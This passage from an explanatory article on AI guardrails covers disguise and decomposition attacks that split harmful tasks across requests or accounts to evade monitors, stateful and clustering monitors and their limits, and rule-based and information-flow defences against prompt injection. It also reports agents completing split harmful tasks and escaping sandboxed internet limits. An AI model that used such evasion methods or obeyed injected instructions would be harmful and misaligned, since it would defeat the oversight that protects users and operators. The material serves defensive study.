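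The final system flagged 0.05% of real queries during a trial from December 2025 to January 2026, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's original system. Some of the flagged queries were presumably harmful, so the rate of false blocks was even lower. But chemists and biologists may have more of their questions refused than most users, because in an earlier test the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

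### What disguise costs the attacker

A chatbot has to understand a disguised request and often has to answer in the same disguise, which can make its answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right. Under two attacks that broke up the question and disguised the answer, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. Guessing would score 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half.

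An attacker who wants help with a difficult scientific task may therefore get past the guard and receive a wrong answer. But the two attacks differed greatly in how much they degraded the model's answers, which suggests that other attacks could degrade them less. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find such attacks. They did not measure how much answers degrade when a disguise makes sense only with the prompt, because neither attack used one.

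Ordinary euphemism probably reduces accuracy less, since the chatbot does not have to decode anything. In Karne's tests, most of the answers to softened requests were harmful, although Karne did not measure whether the euphemism made them less accurate. The loss should also be small when the forbidden act is simple. For example, an AI agent can attach a customer table to an email just as well when the user calls it "the usual spreadsheet".

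## Why does splitting a task defeat rules that judge one step at a time?

Suppose the company in the EDPB's example of the six engineers has an AI assistant that may tell staff a group's total pay but not any one person's pay. An employee asks for the total pay of the six engineers one day and of the team of five the next. The assistant answers both times, so the employee can work out the sixth engineer's pay.

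The perception layer classified both requests correctly, since neither answer alone would reveal an individual's pay. Unlike a false label or a euphemism, which works by making the perception layer misclassify a request, decomposition works even when every classification is correct, because only the answers taken together have the forbidden property.

Even with the true facts about each request, the rule layer would still permit both, so the fault is a gap in the rule that a better classifier can't close. The company could redraft the rule so that the assistant refuses any answer that would reveal an individual's pay when combined with what the same person already has. That covers the example, but it adds a new predicate, because something now has to determine what "the same person already has".

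### Split deposits in US banking law

Banks have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Under the US regulation *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* (eCFR), banks must report every cash transaction of more than $10,000. A customer with $14,000 could make two deposits of $7,000, and a clerk who checked each deposit against the limit would correctly file no report.

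One response is to add the deposits up. According to FindLaw's *§ 31.1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. A query to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, describes a customer who gives $7,000 to each of two agents of the same money-transfer firm on the same day. Each agent's records look innocent because neither agent knows about the other payment. Only the firm knows about both and can add them together.

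The other response is to punish the splitting itself. Since 1986, the U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* has made it a crime to "structure" transactions to evade the reporting rules, punishable by up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The regulatory definition quoted by the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, covers cash in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days. Someone who spreads deposits over several banks and two weeks to avoid a report may escape the aggregation rule but still commits the crime. Because the crime depends on purpose, a shopkeeper who deposits each day's takings for ordinary business reasons does not commit it.

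A guardrail has to decide before it releases an answer, usually with only the requests to go on, whereas a court can investigate a depositor's purpose months later with records from every bank involved. The guardrail can imitate the aggregation rule if it can identify which requests belong together.

### Split questions and split tasks

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of decomposition in language models to two papers from 2024. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov and colleagues) formally described how permissible answers can together leak forbidden information. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt) showed that a weaker model can delegate harmless-looking parts of a task to a stronger model that would refuse the whole task.

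That division of labour raises the question of how much the stronger model contributes. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measure it as "misuse uplift":

uplift = r(attack) − r(weak)

Here r(attack) is the share of forbidden questions that the attacker answers correctly with the stronger model's help, and r(weak) is the share that the weaker model answers correctly alone. The uplift is small if the weaker model can already answer the questions, however well the splitting works, and splitting is unnecessary if the stronger model would answer them directly.

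To find questions that avoid both problems, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 candidate biology questions. They kept the 4,042 whose answers several strong models agreed on, then the 1,227 of those that safety-trained Claude models refused, and finally the 50 that weak models usually got wrong. They also added some questions on cybersecurity.

GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a weak model split the questions into parts and combined GPT-5's answers, the figure rose to 45.3%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. Like disguise, splitting also has a drawback for the attacker. On comparable questions that a strong model would answer, asking for the parts gave worse results than asking for the whole.

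Brown and colleagues then tested whether a guard model, Llama Guard 3, could distinguish parts of the refused questions from parts of similar questions that models answer freely. Its AUROC was 0.60, little better than chance. Training it on examples of the same attack raised its AUROC to 0.76. The same training raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.89 on ordinary attempts to get a whole question past the safeguards.

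GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of these parts, so many of them still looked suspicious. The guard would probably do worse on parts that were entirely innocent.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tried to build tasks with cleaner parts. Their benchmark, DecompBench, gives AI agents 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company, such as altering invoices or falsifying an audit log. The researchers listed 335 neutral actions that an agent could take there, such as querying a database or posting a message, and then wrote 101 task templates by hand. Each template is a graph whose nodes are steps and whose arrows show which steps need the results of others, so no single step completes the task. Software filled the nodes with suitable actions, and a language model described each whole task in words. Finally, GPT-4o split every task into three to nine subtasks, with a mean of six.

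Three guard models judged each subtask in isolation and labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of them harmless. When the researchers checked samples of 150 subtasks, they agreed with each guard at least 94% of the time. The guards judged most subtasks correctly, but this did not help them stop the overall task.

The researchers then gave the tasks to seven agents, clearing the conversation after each subtask as if it had come from a different account:

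| Agents | Whole tasks refused | Split tasks refused | Whole tasks completed | Split tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

A split task counts as refused if the agent declined any of its subtasks. When a split task failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake, and refusals accounted for at most 32.1% of failures. The attacker still needs a capable agent. A small Llama model with its safety training removed failed to complete any of the whole tasks, even though it didn't refuse them.

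Some of the subtasks are not as harmless as a question about total pay. GPT-4o sometimes put an instruction in a file and had a later subtask refer to the file without stating what it would do. A guard that could open the file might flag the subtask. Part of DecompBench's effect therefore comes from concealment and would shrink if guards had more context. Each of the two pay totals, however, would still be harmless on its own, no matter how closely a guard examined it.

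### Keeping a record for each user

A *stateless* guardrail, such as PL-Guard, judges only the current request and its answer. A *stateful* monitor also uses a record of what came before.

The simplest record is a ledger of what each user has obtained. The developer lists the pieces that each forbidden outcome requires, and the monitor adds a piece to the user's ledger whenever it releases one. If L is the set of pieces the user already has, C is what the new answer would supply, and I is a forbidden set, the monitor blocks the request when

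I ⊆ L ∪ C

In the pay example, the forbidden set contains the total for six engineers and the total for five of them. An employee may have either total, but the monitor blocks whichever one they request second. Because the monitor blocks only the request that would complete the set, most honest users would never notice the ledger.

A ledger like this can prevent only combinations that someone has listed. Brown and colleagues tested a looser record that needs no list. For each user, it keeps the 30 prompts that a guard model has scored as most suspicious, and a language model then judges them together. Llama-3-70B's AUROC rose from 0.71 on single prompts to 0.86 on users, while that of the specially trained Llama Guard rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Keeping the most suspicious prompts also held up better than keeping the most recent ones, because a record of recent prompts soon lost the harmful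 requests of users who asked for many other things. But even the record of suspicious prompts led to many more false blocks when harmful requests made up only a small share of an attacker's traffic.

A monitor has a good chance of catching a split task if all the parts arrive in one conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built 582 conversations in which a user leads an agent through a split task, with a median of seven requests each. With false flags limited to 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor that received only the agent's current message caught 78.4% of the harmful conversations. Monitors that used the whole conversation so far caught between 93% and 96%.

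The flags often came at the wrong point. Pramod and colleagues define a "harm window" that runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the moment it carries out the final aim. The best monitor raised its first flag inside this window in only 49.5% of the harmful conversations, and nearly all the other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. An early flag still stops an attack, but a monitor that flags preparation will also tend to flag honest users who prepare in the same way. Most monitors also flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, so no harm followed.

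A per-user record fails if one person has several accounts, because each account's record is incomplete. In 2025, Anthropic pieced together evidence from separate sessions to uncover an espionage campaign that had divided its work this way.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this while requests are still arriving. A standard monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. Software then converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and groups the request with similar earlier ones from any account. If a cluster accumulates enough suspicious material, or a request is fairly suspicious on its own, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Comparing each request with a summary of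 each cluster is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

The researchers split each cyberattack among many accounts and hid it in ordinary coding and web traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked at least one of its requests. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to 1, the clustering monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and blocked 1.47% of harmless conversations. At the same rate of false blocks, a monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55%. At 10 to 1, the clustering monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attacks but blocked a larger share of harmless conversations (2.35–3.09%).

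The clustering monitor stopped more attacks at a fixed rate of false blocks. Testers who knew how it worked spent two months attacking successive versions. They found that related requests could land in different clusters, and that ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster too long and cause false blocks. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems, but they say a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

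The clustering monitor groups requests by similarity, which works if the parts of an attack resemble each other more than they resemble other people's ordinary work.

### Two situations with the same record

Suppose one employee asks the pay assistant for the total pay of six engineers, and another asks for the total for five of them. They can work out the sixth engineer's salary only if they share their answers, but the assistant's record is the same whether they do or not.

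Sun and colleagues prove this in general. In their proof, an *operation* is one piece that a task requires, such as a single total in the pay example. A *linkable group* is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example because they come from the same account. The service does not know who combines the answers afterwards. One attacker may control several linkable groups, and several unrelated people may share one.

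The proof compares two situations. A task requires operations A, B and C, and three linkable groups each request one of them. In the first, one attacker controls all three groups and combines the answers elsewhere. In the second, the groups belong to three strangers who never meet. The requests have the same wording, accounts, order and timing in both situations.

Any monitor bases its decisions on this record, perhaps with some random choices. The record is the same in both situations, so no monitor can use it to distinguish them, and if the random choices are also the same, the decisions must be too. If the monitor releases all three answers, the attack succeeds in the first situation and nobody is harmed in the second. If it blocks one of them, it stops the attack in the first situation but refuses a stranger in the second.

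A more capable model would not help, because the record is the same in both situations, and so is anything a model could compute from it. Sun and colleagues extend the proof to embeddings, suspicion scores, the chatbot's internal activations and its draft answers. Kang and colleagues' proof has the same form, but their guardrail lacked the conversation, which a developer could supply. In Sun and colleagues' proof, the missing fact is what people do with the answers outside the service.

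The proof still allows one of the two situations to be more likely than the other. If three new accounts request three rare and complementary operations within a minute, a single attacker is the more likely explanation. Sun and colleagues accept that accounts, timing and similar requests can provide such statistical clues. The more often honest users make the same requests in the same way, the less a monitor can rely on these clues.

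### The price in false blocks

Suppose a task requires three operations, and honest users make 20 requests for the first, 30 for the second and 50 for the third. An attacker makes one request for each, and the monitor cannot distinguish these from the honest requests. To be certain of stopping the task, the monitor has to block every request for one of the operations. Blocking the first affects the fewest honest requests, but it still blocks 20 out of 100.

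The monitor could instead toss a coin and block all the requests for that operation only on heads. This stops the attack half the time and costs ten false blocks on average. If B is the average number of false blocks, the lowest success rate to which the monitor can hold the attacker is

1 − B/20

If the company allows false blocks on only 1% of the honest requests, B is 1 and the attacker still succeeds 95% of the time.

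For many tasks at once, Sun and colleagues replace the 20 with D. To calculate D, they take the operation with the fewest honest requests in each task and add up those counts. In their dataset, D is 1,998 out of 11,393 honest requests, so stopping every task would block 17.5% of honest requests. With false blocks limited to 1%, no monitor could keep the attacker's success rate below about 94% on every task. The formula assumes that the attacker gets one attempt at each operation, that no two tasks share an operation, and that the monitor can't see any difference between the attacker's requests and honest ones.

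If something visible separates honest users from attackers, the monitor can stop the attacks while blocking far fewer honest requests. For example, honest users might have established accounts that the service recognises, while the attacker has only new ones. For each task, the monitor could then pick one operation and block the first request for it from any new account. In Sun and colleagues' data, this stopped every attack and blocked about 0.8% of the honest requests. When the honest requests also came from new accounts, that share rose back to 17.5%.

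To test real monitors, Sun and colleagues wrote 500 programming tasks with unauthorised aims and ran them only in an isolated test environment. They used nine to develop the method and checked the other 491. A task qualified if two commercial models refused the whole task, a local model without safeguards could not complete it alone, and the separately requested parts passed their tests and worked together. Of the 262 tasks that qualified, they kept the 91 for which they had at least ten honest requests for every operation.

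These tasks require 365 operations in total, or about four each. The 11,393 honest requests ask for the same operations in harmless contexts. Language models wrote these requests, and each answer had to pass the same test as the answer to the attacker's request. The researchers also prepared 1.5 million unrelated requests, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.

A monitor was allowed to block at most 1% of the matching honest requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones. The table shows the ten policies on the main test, in which the attacker made one attempt at each operation. All ten stayed within the 0.5% limit.

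| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matching honest requests blocked | Within the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Guard model that reads the current request | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Search for similar earlier requests | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Clusters with a language-model judge | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Ledger with a language-model judge | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Running summary with a language-model judge | 97.6% | 0.64% | Yes |
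| Word patterns in the current request | 94.6% | 1.32% | No |
| Language model with the history and a list of tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | No |
| Nearest match to a list of operations, with a ledger | 93.9% | 1.42% | No |
| Exact ledger shared by all users | 0% | 22.3% | No |

The best policy within the limits, the running summary, did no better than chance. A monitor that blocked 0.64% of requests at random would let about 97.5% of attacks succeed if each task needed four requests. Sun and colleagues also found no reliable evidence that any policy within the limits blocked the attacker's requests more often than the matching honest ones.

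The researchers gave the shared ledger the exact operation that each request supplied, which is information no real monitor would have. The ledger stopped every attack, but it also counted requests from unrelated people as parts of the same attack. In the pay example, once anyone had asked for the total for six engineers, nobody else could ask about the team of five. When the researchers gave each linkable group its own exact ledger, no honest requests were blocked, but every attacker who used a new account for each request succeeded.

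On 11 other task families that the developers had not used to train or adjust the monitors, every policy within both limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed. The running summary reduced the attack success rate on these tasks to 2.5%, but only by blocking 64.7% of the matching honest requests.

Five of the monitors' eight scoring methods distinguished requests for the listed operations from unrelated requests with an AUROC of about 0.97 or higher. Several also seemed to distinguish the attacker's requests from the matching honest ones, but the researchers found that all the honest requests began with the same template. When they removed it, the scores fell to between 0.49 and 0.54, close to chance. They had built the honest requests to match the attacker's, which partly guaranteed this result. The result supports the claim that recognising an operation does not reveal who will use it, but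 it does not measure how often honest users make such requests in practice.

This also helps explain why clustering worked in one study and failed in the other. In Brown and colleagues' test, the harmless traffic was ordinary coding and web work, so the parts of an attack could stand out. Sun and colleagues surrounded each part with legitimate requests for the same thing. Their adapted version of the clustering monitor also gave almost every request the same score, so its failure is weak evidence against the original monitor.

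The 1% limit deserves scrutiny too, because it applies only to people who request the listed operations. If π is the share of honest traffic that does so, the overall rate of false blocks is

π × (rate for matching requests) + (1 − π) × (rate for unrelated requests)

If one honest request in 1,000 asks for a listed operation, the exact shared ledger would block only about 0.02% of all honest requests. Most users would never notice, but people whose work depends on those operations would have more than a fifth of their requests for them blocked. A provider might accept that rate for help with weapons but not for routine programming. Sun and colleagues do not know π for any real service, and a real ledger would also sometimes misidentify the operation a request supplies.

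### Evidence from outside the record

The proof assumes that the service knows only the requests, its own account data and whatever it can compute from them, that users can combine the answers elsewhere, and that no linkable group completes the task alone. Sun and colleagues list several measures that break one of these assumptions.

One option is to link accounts to people. If a provider verifies that three accounts belong to the same person, it can keep one ledger for all three. The identity checks that Anthropic and OpenAI already use for cybersecurity work could support this, with the same loss of privacy. They would not connect two people who cooperate, such as the employees at lunch. As Kothamasu and colleagues point out, an attacker could also take different parts of a task to different models, and one company's ledger would not include what another company's model supplied. US law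 covers deposits at several banks because investigators can obtain all the records afterwards, but AI providers would have to share information about their users while the requests were still arriving.

A provider can also charge a fee for new accounts or impose a waiting period. The fee would have to be high to stop a valuable attack. Sun and colleagues' tasks need about four operations on average, so even if an attacker used a separate account for each operation, a $20 fee would add only about $80 to a typical attack, while every honest newcomer would pay $20. A fee like this would do more against people who attempt hundreds of tasks.

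Controlling what happens to the answers may be more practical for companies that run their own agents. A chatbot's user can copy an answer and use it anywhere, but an agent often acts on systems that the company owns. In DecompBench, every subtask changed the same simulated company's databases and files. In that setting, the company can inspect the combined effect of the requests, however many accounts they came from. For example, ordinary code could check a new audit log entry for a false date before the company accepts it.

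The pay assistant could avoid the question of who talks to whom by giving totals only for fixed departments that do not overlap. No two totals from the same month would then differ by one person, but managers would lose the figures for smaller teams. The company would also have to delay or round the totals whenever someone joined or left, since comparing one month with the next could otherwise reveal that person's pay.

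## Which rules can be enforced without a model's judgement?

A rule that allows pay totals only for fixed departments can be enforced without a model. The requested total is either on the company's list or not, and rewording the request does not change the list. An attacker also can't use rewording to change any other condition that ordinary code can look up, such as a database field, a value that an agent passes to a software tool, or a record of where some text came from. This resistance to rewording is the strongest argument that formal rules shrink the attack surface.

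Suppose an airline's AI agent can cancel tickets, and customers may cancel only their own. A neural guardrail would read the conversation and judge whose ticket it is. A symbolic guardrail runs a line of code whenever the agent tries to cancel one:

```
user == ticket.user
```

If customer 4417 has logged in and the database lists customer 9032 as the ticket's owner, the code refuses to cancel the ticket. The customer can say that a supervisor approved the cancellation, or call it a "correction", but the code compares only the two customer numbers.

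The check is only as reliable as the source of those numbers. Hong and colleagues, who use this example, built the check for the airline tasks in τ²-bench. The benchmark's cancellation tool took only a ticket number, so they added a field for the user's ID, which the agent fills in. A customer who convinced the agent that they were customer 9032 could therefore get past the check. Taking the ID from the login session, which the agent cannot edit, would prevent this.

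### How many rules code can enforce

Hong and colleagues first looked for rules precise enough to enforce, then asked which of them code could enforce. They reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of AI agents. Of these, 49 (61%) state no rules, and 19 (24%) give only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Only seven state rules specific enough to check an agent's actions against, and the other five were unclear.

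A benchmark without stated rules can be inconsistent. In one benchmark for sales assistants, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, a question about whether a potential customer is "qualified", but it is supposed to answer an almost identical question in another task.

The researchers then examined three policies in detail. Two came from existing benchmarks, τ²-bench's airline and CAR-bench's in-car voice assistant. For the third, they had language models generate a policy for MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records. After removing sentences that placed no requirement on the agent, they had 126 requirements, and they checked whether any of six mechanisms could enforce each one:

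| Mechanism | Airline example |
|---|---|
| API validation, which checks a tool call before it runs | Compare the ticket's owner with the user |
| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer |
| User confirmation | Have the program ask the customer to confirm, instead of the agent |
| Response template | Show a fixed summary after a cancellation |
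| Temporal logic, which controls the order of actions | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | Keep other passengers' data from reaching the agent |

Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), including 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records. The first four mechanisms, which take little effort to build, were enough for 88 of the 93. API validation alone covered 81% of the enforceable airline requirements.

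The 74% comes from three policies, one of them machine-written, so it may not hold elsewhere. All five benchmarks with rules that apply across tasks cover agents built for a single domain, where developers can list the tools and forbidden actions in advance. The count also weights every requirement equally, but an attacker may need only one that code cannot enforce.

Hong and colleagues next ran the agents with and without the checks. In both cases the agent had the full policy in its prompt.

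| Test | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, user tries to cause a violation, GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the checks, violations fell to zero in every test. This was certain in advance, because the same code both defined and blocked violations. Agents also completed more ordinary tasks with the checks in all four comparisons, although chance could easily explain the airline improvements. When the code blocks a call, it returns a message naming the broken rule, and the agent can often find a permitted way to finish the task.

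Some enforceable rules still need expert knowledge. The researchers implemented 23 of the 34 enforceable rules for medical records. Ten of the remaining 11 would have required a medical expert to supply facts such as the right dosage units for each drug.

### What still needs interpretation

The requirements that code could not enforce were of four kinds:

- Rules about style, such as a medical assistant having to remain neutral.
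- Rules against making up information.
- Rules about procedure, such as asking for a customer's details before the details of the trip.
- Rules that need common sense to interpret.

Redesigning the agent can solve some of these problems. For example, a developer could enforce the booking procedure by giving each stage to a separate agent. Common sense is harder to replace. The airline's policy includes the rule "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it". A customer might write, "I spent the night on the airport floor. What are you going to do about it?" Code can search that message for words, but a person or a model has to decide whether it is an explicit request.

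Hong and colleagues suggest a more precise substitute, which blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this perfectly, but a customer who asks for "some money back" gets nothing. The agent could also tell customers to reply "compensation" if they want $100. The policy forbids this unprompted offer, but the check would pass once a customer replied.

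Other rules depend on both recorded facts and customers' claims. τ²-bench's airline policy allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) translates this policy into code and describes a customer who booked by accident and then calls it a "change of plans". The new description doesn't help the customer, because insurance covers neither reason and the other grounds are recorded in the database. But an insured customer could falsely claim to be ill, which is a covered reason, so the airline would need a doctor's note or some other credential to check the claim.

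Many policies use words such as "sensitive" and "harmful". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that formal policy languages cannot express these concepts because what counts as sensitive or harmful depends on context. A developer has to define them in terms that a program can check, such as a list of files, or leave the judgement to a model.

### Labels that follow the data

Some rules depend on where information has been. In an attack called prompt injection, for example, an agent might read a supplier's document that contains hidden instructions to email the company's secrets to a stranger. The email is hard to judge by its wording because the instructions can include a plausible reason for sending it.

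*Information-flow control* avoids relying on a model's judgement by tracking the data. It labels each piece of data when it enters the system and passes the label on to everything derived from it. The label records the data's origin, so describing the data differently later does not change the label.

FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues first circulated in February 2026, does this for AI agents. It records every message, tool call and tool result, and links each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. If the agent reads an untrusted document, the label "tainted" spread along those links to whatever the agent does next. A second label does the same for secrets. Before any action takes effect, the system applies rules such as this one:

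```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The rule blocks any action that sends something outside the company and depends on both untrusted text and secret data. An agent that has read only the supplier's document can still email a summary of it to an outsider.

Palumbo and colleagues tested this with a document whose hidden text claimed that executives had authorised the disclosure. When the agent had only a prompt instruction to protect secrets, the claim persuaded it to send confidential merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them, because the claim had no effect on the rule, and it still completed a legitimate internal email in all five trials. This was a small test of one attack on a small model, GPT-4.1-mini.

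Two systems from 2025 took related approaches. CaMeL separates the plan for a task from the data the agent reads while doing it, so the data cannot change the plan. FIDES builds information-flow labels into the agent's planner and can hide tool results from the planner.

Labels can block a lot of legitimate work because a language model mixes everything it reads. Software cannot determine which inputs influenced a particular sentence, so it has to give the sentence the labels of all of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the result "label explosion". Once the model has read enough, every output carries every label, and the labels no longer distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

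Palumbo and colleagues measured this drawback on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attacks in the material an agent reads while it does ordinary tasks. They ran two policies in FORGE. The policy from FIDES forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. Their own policy checks whether the user requested the action and where its target came from.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
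|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE's own policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Both policies stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed almost twice as many ordinary tasks under the narrower one. It still failed about a quarter of the ordinary tasks it completed without enforcement.

Developers can recover some of this work with exceptions. *Declassification* allows the release of selected secret data, and *endorsement* lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for one purpose. Both are exception predicates, so they need evidence that an attacker cannot write, such as a certificate that a table is anonymous for a particular recipient.

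### Who assigns the first label

The guarantee that Palumbo and colleagues give for FORGE depends on every relevant action passing through the monitor and on the monitor receiving accurate facts.

In the email test, the code used a document's file path to decide whether it was untrusted, and each file already had a secrecy level. If an employee had saved the merger plans as an unclassified file, FORGE would have accurately tracked the wrong label. An attacker who can get a document into a trusted folder can have it labelled as trusted. Both mistakes let a correct rule permit a forbidden act, even though neither involves a model.

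The other assumption failed when AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents were running in internal OpenAI tests that restricted their internet access. The tests blocked direct connections, but the agents could still reach the internet through a shared service for downloading software packages, which could send requests on their behalf.

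*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides the facts that its rules use into those that code computes from the system's state, those that a language model extracts from text, and combinations of the two. The facts that the model extracts include the origin of a tool's arguments, such as whether an email address came from the user or from a web page. An attacker might therefore be able to mislead ActGov about an argument's origin, which is harder in a system where code records the origin as the data arrive.

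Before deployment, ActGov uses a solver to search for any combination of facts under which its policies would permit something that a safety requirement forbids. This check can reveal a missing or conflicting rule, but it cannot show whether the model has supplied a false fact.

In tests with four agent models, no attack succeeded against ActGov on AgentDojo, and at most 0.7% did on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The tests used the benchmarks' own attacks, which were not designed to mislead the model that extracts the facts. The policies also transferred badly. DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 60% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks when ActGov used a policy developed for that benchmark, but only 10% when it used one developed for AgentDojo.

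### Errors in translating a policy

Most company policies are written in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured what goes wrong when a language model does the translation.

The NOMOS system first splits a policy into clauses. A language model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools that the resulting rule should control. The model does this five times, and the system keeps the versions that win a majority vote. Ordinary code checks whether each rule can work with the available tools. The finished rules go into a gate that checks every tool call without using a model.

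The code repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for τ²-bench's airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for its online shop (13%). In one case, the shop's policy required the agent to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation by looking up their email address, or their name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two look-up tools that perform the authentication, so no customer could ever have been authenticated. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate run, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work.

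Developers are more likely to miss a rule that never blocks anything than one that blocks everything. On AgentDojo, NOMOS attached a rule about unknown recipients to an email tool, but the rule never took effect because it looked for a value called "recipient", while the tool called it "recipients". In the benchmark's office tasks, which involve email, calendars and files, five of six links between a rule and a tool were inactive for similar reasons. Attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% without any protection. When the researchers recompiled the policy with a check for this fault, none of 560 attacks succeeded.

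These checks establish that a rule can operate, not that it means the same as the original clause. Yu and colleagues found several working rules with the wrong meaning:

- A telecoms policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule forbade payment requests when a bill was overdue.
- An airline clause said that basic economy flights could not be modified. The compiled rule also blocked changes of cabin, which another clause allowed.
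- A travel policy allowed the agent to create only calendar events whose title and participants the user had requested. The compiled rule checked only that the user had requested some change. After a user asked for an email, it let through a calendar event that an attacker had requested.

Replaying old conversations exposed the telecoms error, because the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. The cabin error was harder to find because the researchers had made the same mistake in a separate set of rules they wrote by hand to measure violations.

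Even an accurately read rule can be enforced in more than one way. The airline's policy requires the customer to say "yes" before the agent changes a booking. FORGE's version accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the earlier conversation, so a "yes" to one change can also authorise another. NOMOS counts each confirmation for only one attempt, so when a booking failed because of a formatting error, it blocked the agent from retrying it even though the customer had already agreed.

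No automatic test can settle whether a policy has been translated faithfully into formal rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that natural language is ambiguous, so any automated comparison between a policy and its formal version is itself probabilistic. A model's judgement therefore still affects the system, but only before deployment, when an attacker's requests cannot influence it. The airline policy became only ten rules, few enough for a person to read and correct.

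The results suggest that imperfect translation can still be worthwhile. Measured against the hand-written rules, the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. More than half of the shop's remaining violations concerned two clauses that NOMOS had not turned into rules.

### An exact check on the wrong property

Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on AgentDojo's banking tasks. One rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who already appeared in the account's transaction history. Other rules covered passwords and changes that the user had not requested. The gate took its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, not from the agent's claims.

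Without the gate, 46.5% of the attacks succeeded, compared with none of 288 with it. In another 144 attacks, the hidden text also claimed that the user had approved the payment and that the recipient was known, but none of these succeeded either. Across both tests, the agent tried to follow the attacker's instructions in 183 cases, by paying the attacker's account or using the attacker's password, and the gate blocked every attempt.

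AgentDojo does not provide a banking policy, so the researchers wrote one themselves, knowing what the attacks were. The airline and shop results do not have this problem because those policies came with the benchmark. Even so, the banking test is good evidence that false claims have little effect on a check that does not use them.

The gate let through some payments that the user had not requested. In 8 of the 288 attacks (2.8%), the agent followed the hidden instructions only in part and sent money to someone already in the account's history. The attacker had asked for a payment that mentioned the account number of someone the user had recently had dinner with, and in most of these cases the agent paid that person instead. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, 11 of 140 attacks diverted money this way. Four payments totaling $40,000 came from one task in which the user had only asked a question.

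The recipients in all these cases really were in the history, so the gate had the correct facts, but its condition was flawed. "This person has appeared in the history" is a *proxy predicate*, a condition that code can check exactly but that only approximates what the policy is meant to ensure, in this case that the user wants this payment. An attacker who cannot get a false statement accepted as fact can look for cases that satisfy the proxy but not the policy's purpose.

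If a rule allows payments to anyone in the user's transaction history, an attacker might get onto that list by sending the user a small payment. AgentDojo's attacks cannot add transactions, so the tests did not cover this. Yu and colleagues suggest accepting only certain transactions, for example based on their direction or age, or asking the user to confirm.

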